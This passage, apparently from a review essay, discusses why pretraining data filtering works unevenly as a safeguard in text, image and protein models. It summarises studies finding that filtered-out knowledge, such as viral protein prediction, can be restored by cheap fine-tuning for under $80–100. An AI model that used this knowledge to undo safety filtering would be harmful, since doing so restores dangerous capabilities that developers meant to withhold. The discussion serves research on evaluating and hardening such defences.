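One explanation for the difference between text and images is that technical knowledge consists of many separate facts, while a visual concept is compact. Kamachee and colleagues note that DreamBooth can teach an image model to depict a particular person from three to five pictures. An image model can also combine harmless parts into an unwanted picture, as Friedrich and colleagues think theirs did. It is harder to see how a language model could work out the result of a laboratory experiment from unrelated facts, though Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless text.

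Users can also check a picture more easily than a technical answer. They can keep generating images until they see the one they want, but someone following technical instructions may need every step to be right and may not be able to spot a mistake. If a project takes 20 steps and the model has an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each one right, it will get all 20 right only about 12 per cent of the time. A filter that only makes a model less reliable could therefore be more useful for technical knowledge than for images.

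The failures of text filtering fit this explanation fairly well. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering toxic text did not reliably make models harder to misuse. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Similarly, Friedrich and colleagues found that filtering reduced nudity in images but had no consistent effect on hateful pictures. A result from Casper and colleagues fits less well. The effects of filtering seem to last when it covers an entire scientific field but not when it covers a niche topic, even though a niche topic also consists of precise facts. Perhaps a model needs less text to relearn a narrow subject, or related material still covers much of it.

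Protein models provide a sharper test. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn patterns in protein sequences much as a language model learns patterns in text. They removed viral proteins from the pretraining data, which made the models worse at predicting those proteins but left their other abilities largely intact. If the simple version of the explanation were right, such extensive technical knowledge should have been expensive to restore. But further training on the missing sequences restored it for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

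Most of those sequences are public, so Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding them. They estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100 for someone who already had a suitable dataset. The amount of knowledge evidently matters less than how hard the data is to obtain. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) re-tested the *Deep Ignorance* models and dispute that missing information explains their resistance. If they are right, even this account is incomplete.

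Some image results don't fit either. ResAlign kept nudity suppressed through harmless fine-tuning, so a visual concept doesn't always come back easily by accident. The suppression held up less well against fine-tuning on explicit pictures, which are easy to find.

Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access both to models and to the data needed to restore a dangerous ability. This could work in a specialised technical field where few people hold the important data. It would do little for image models, because anyone with an internet connection can get photographs of ordinary people and lawful pornography.
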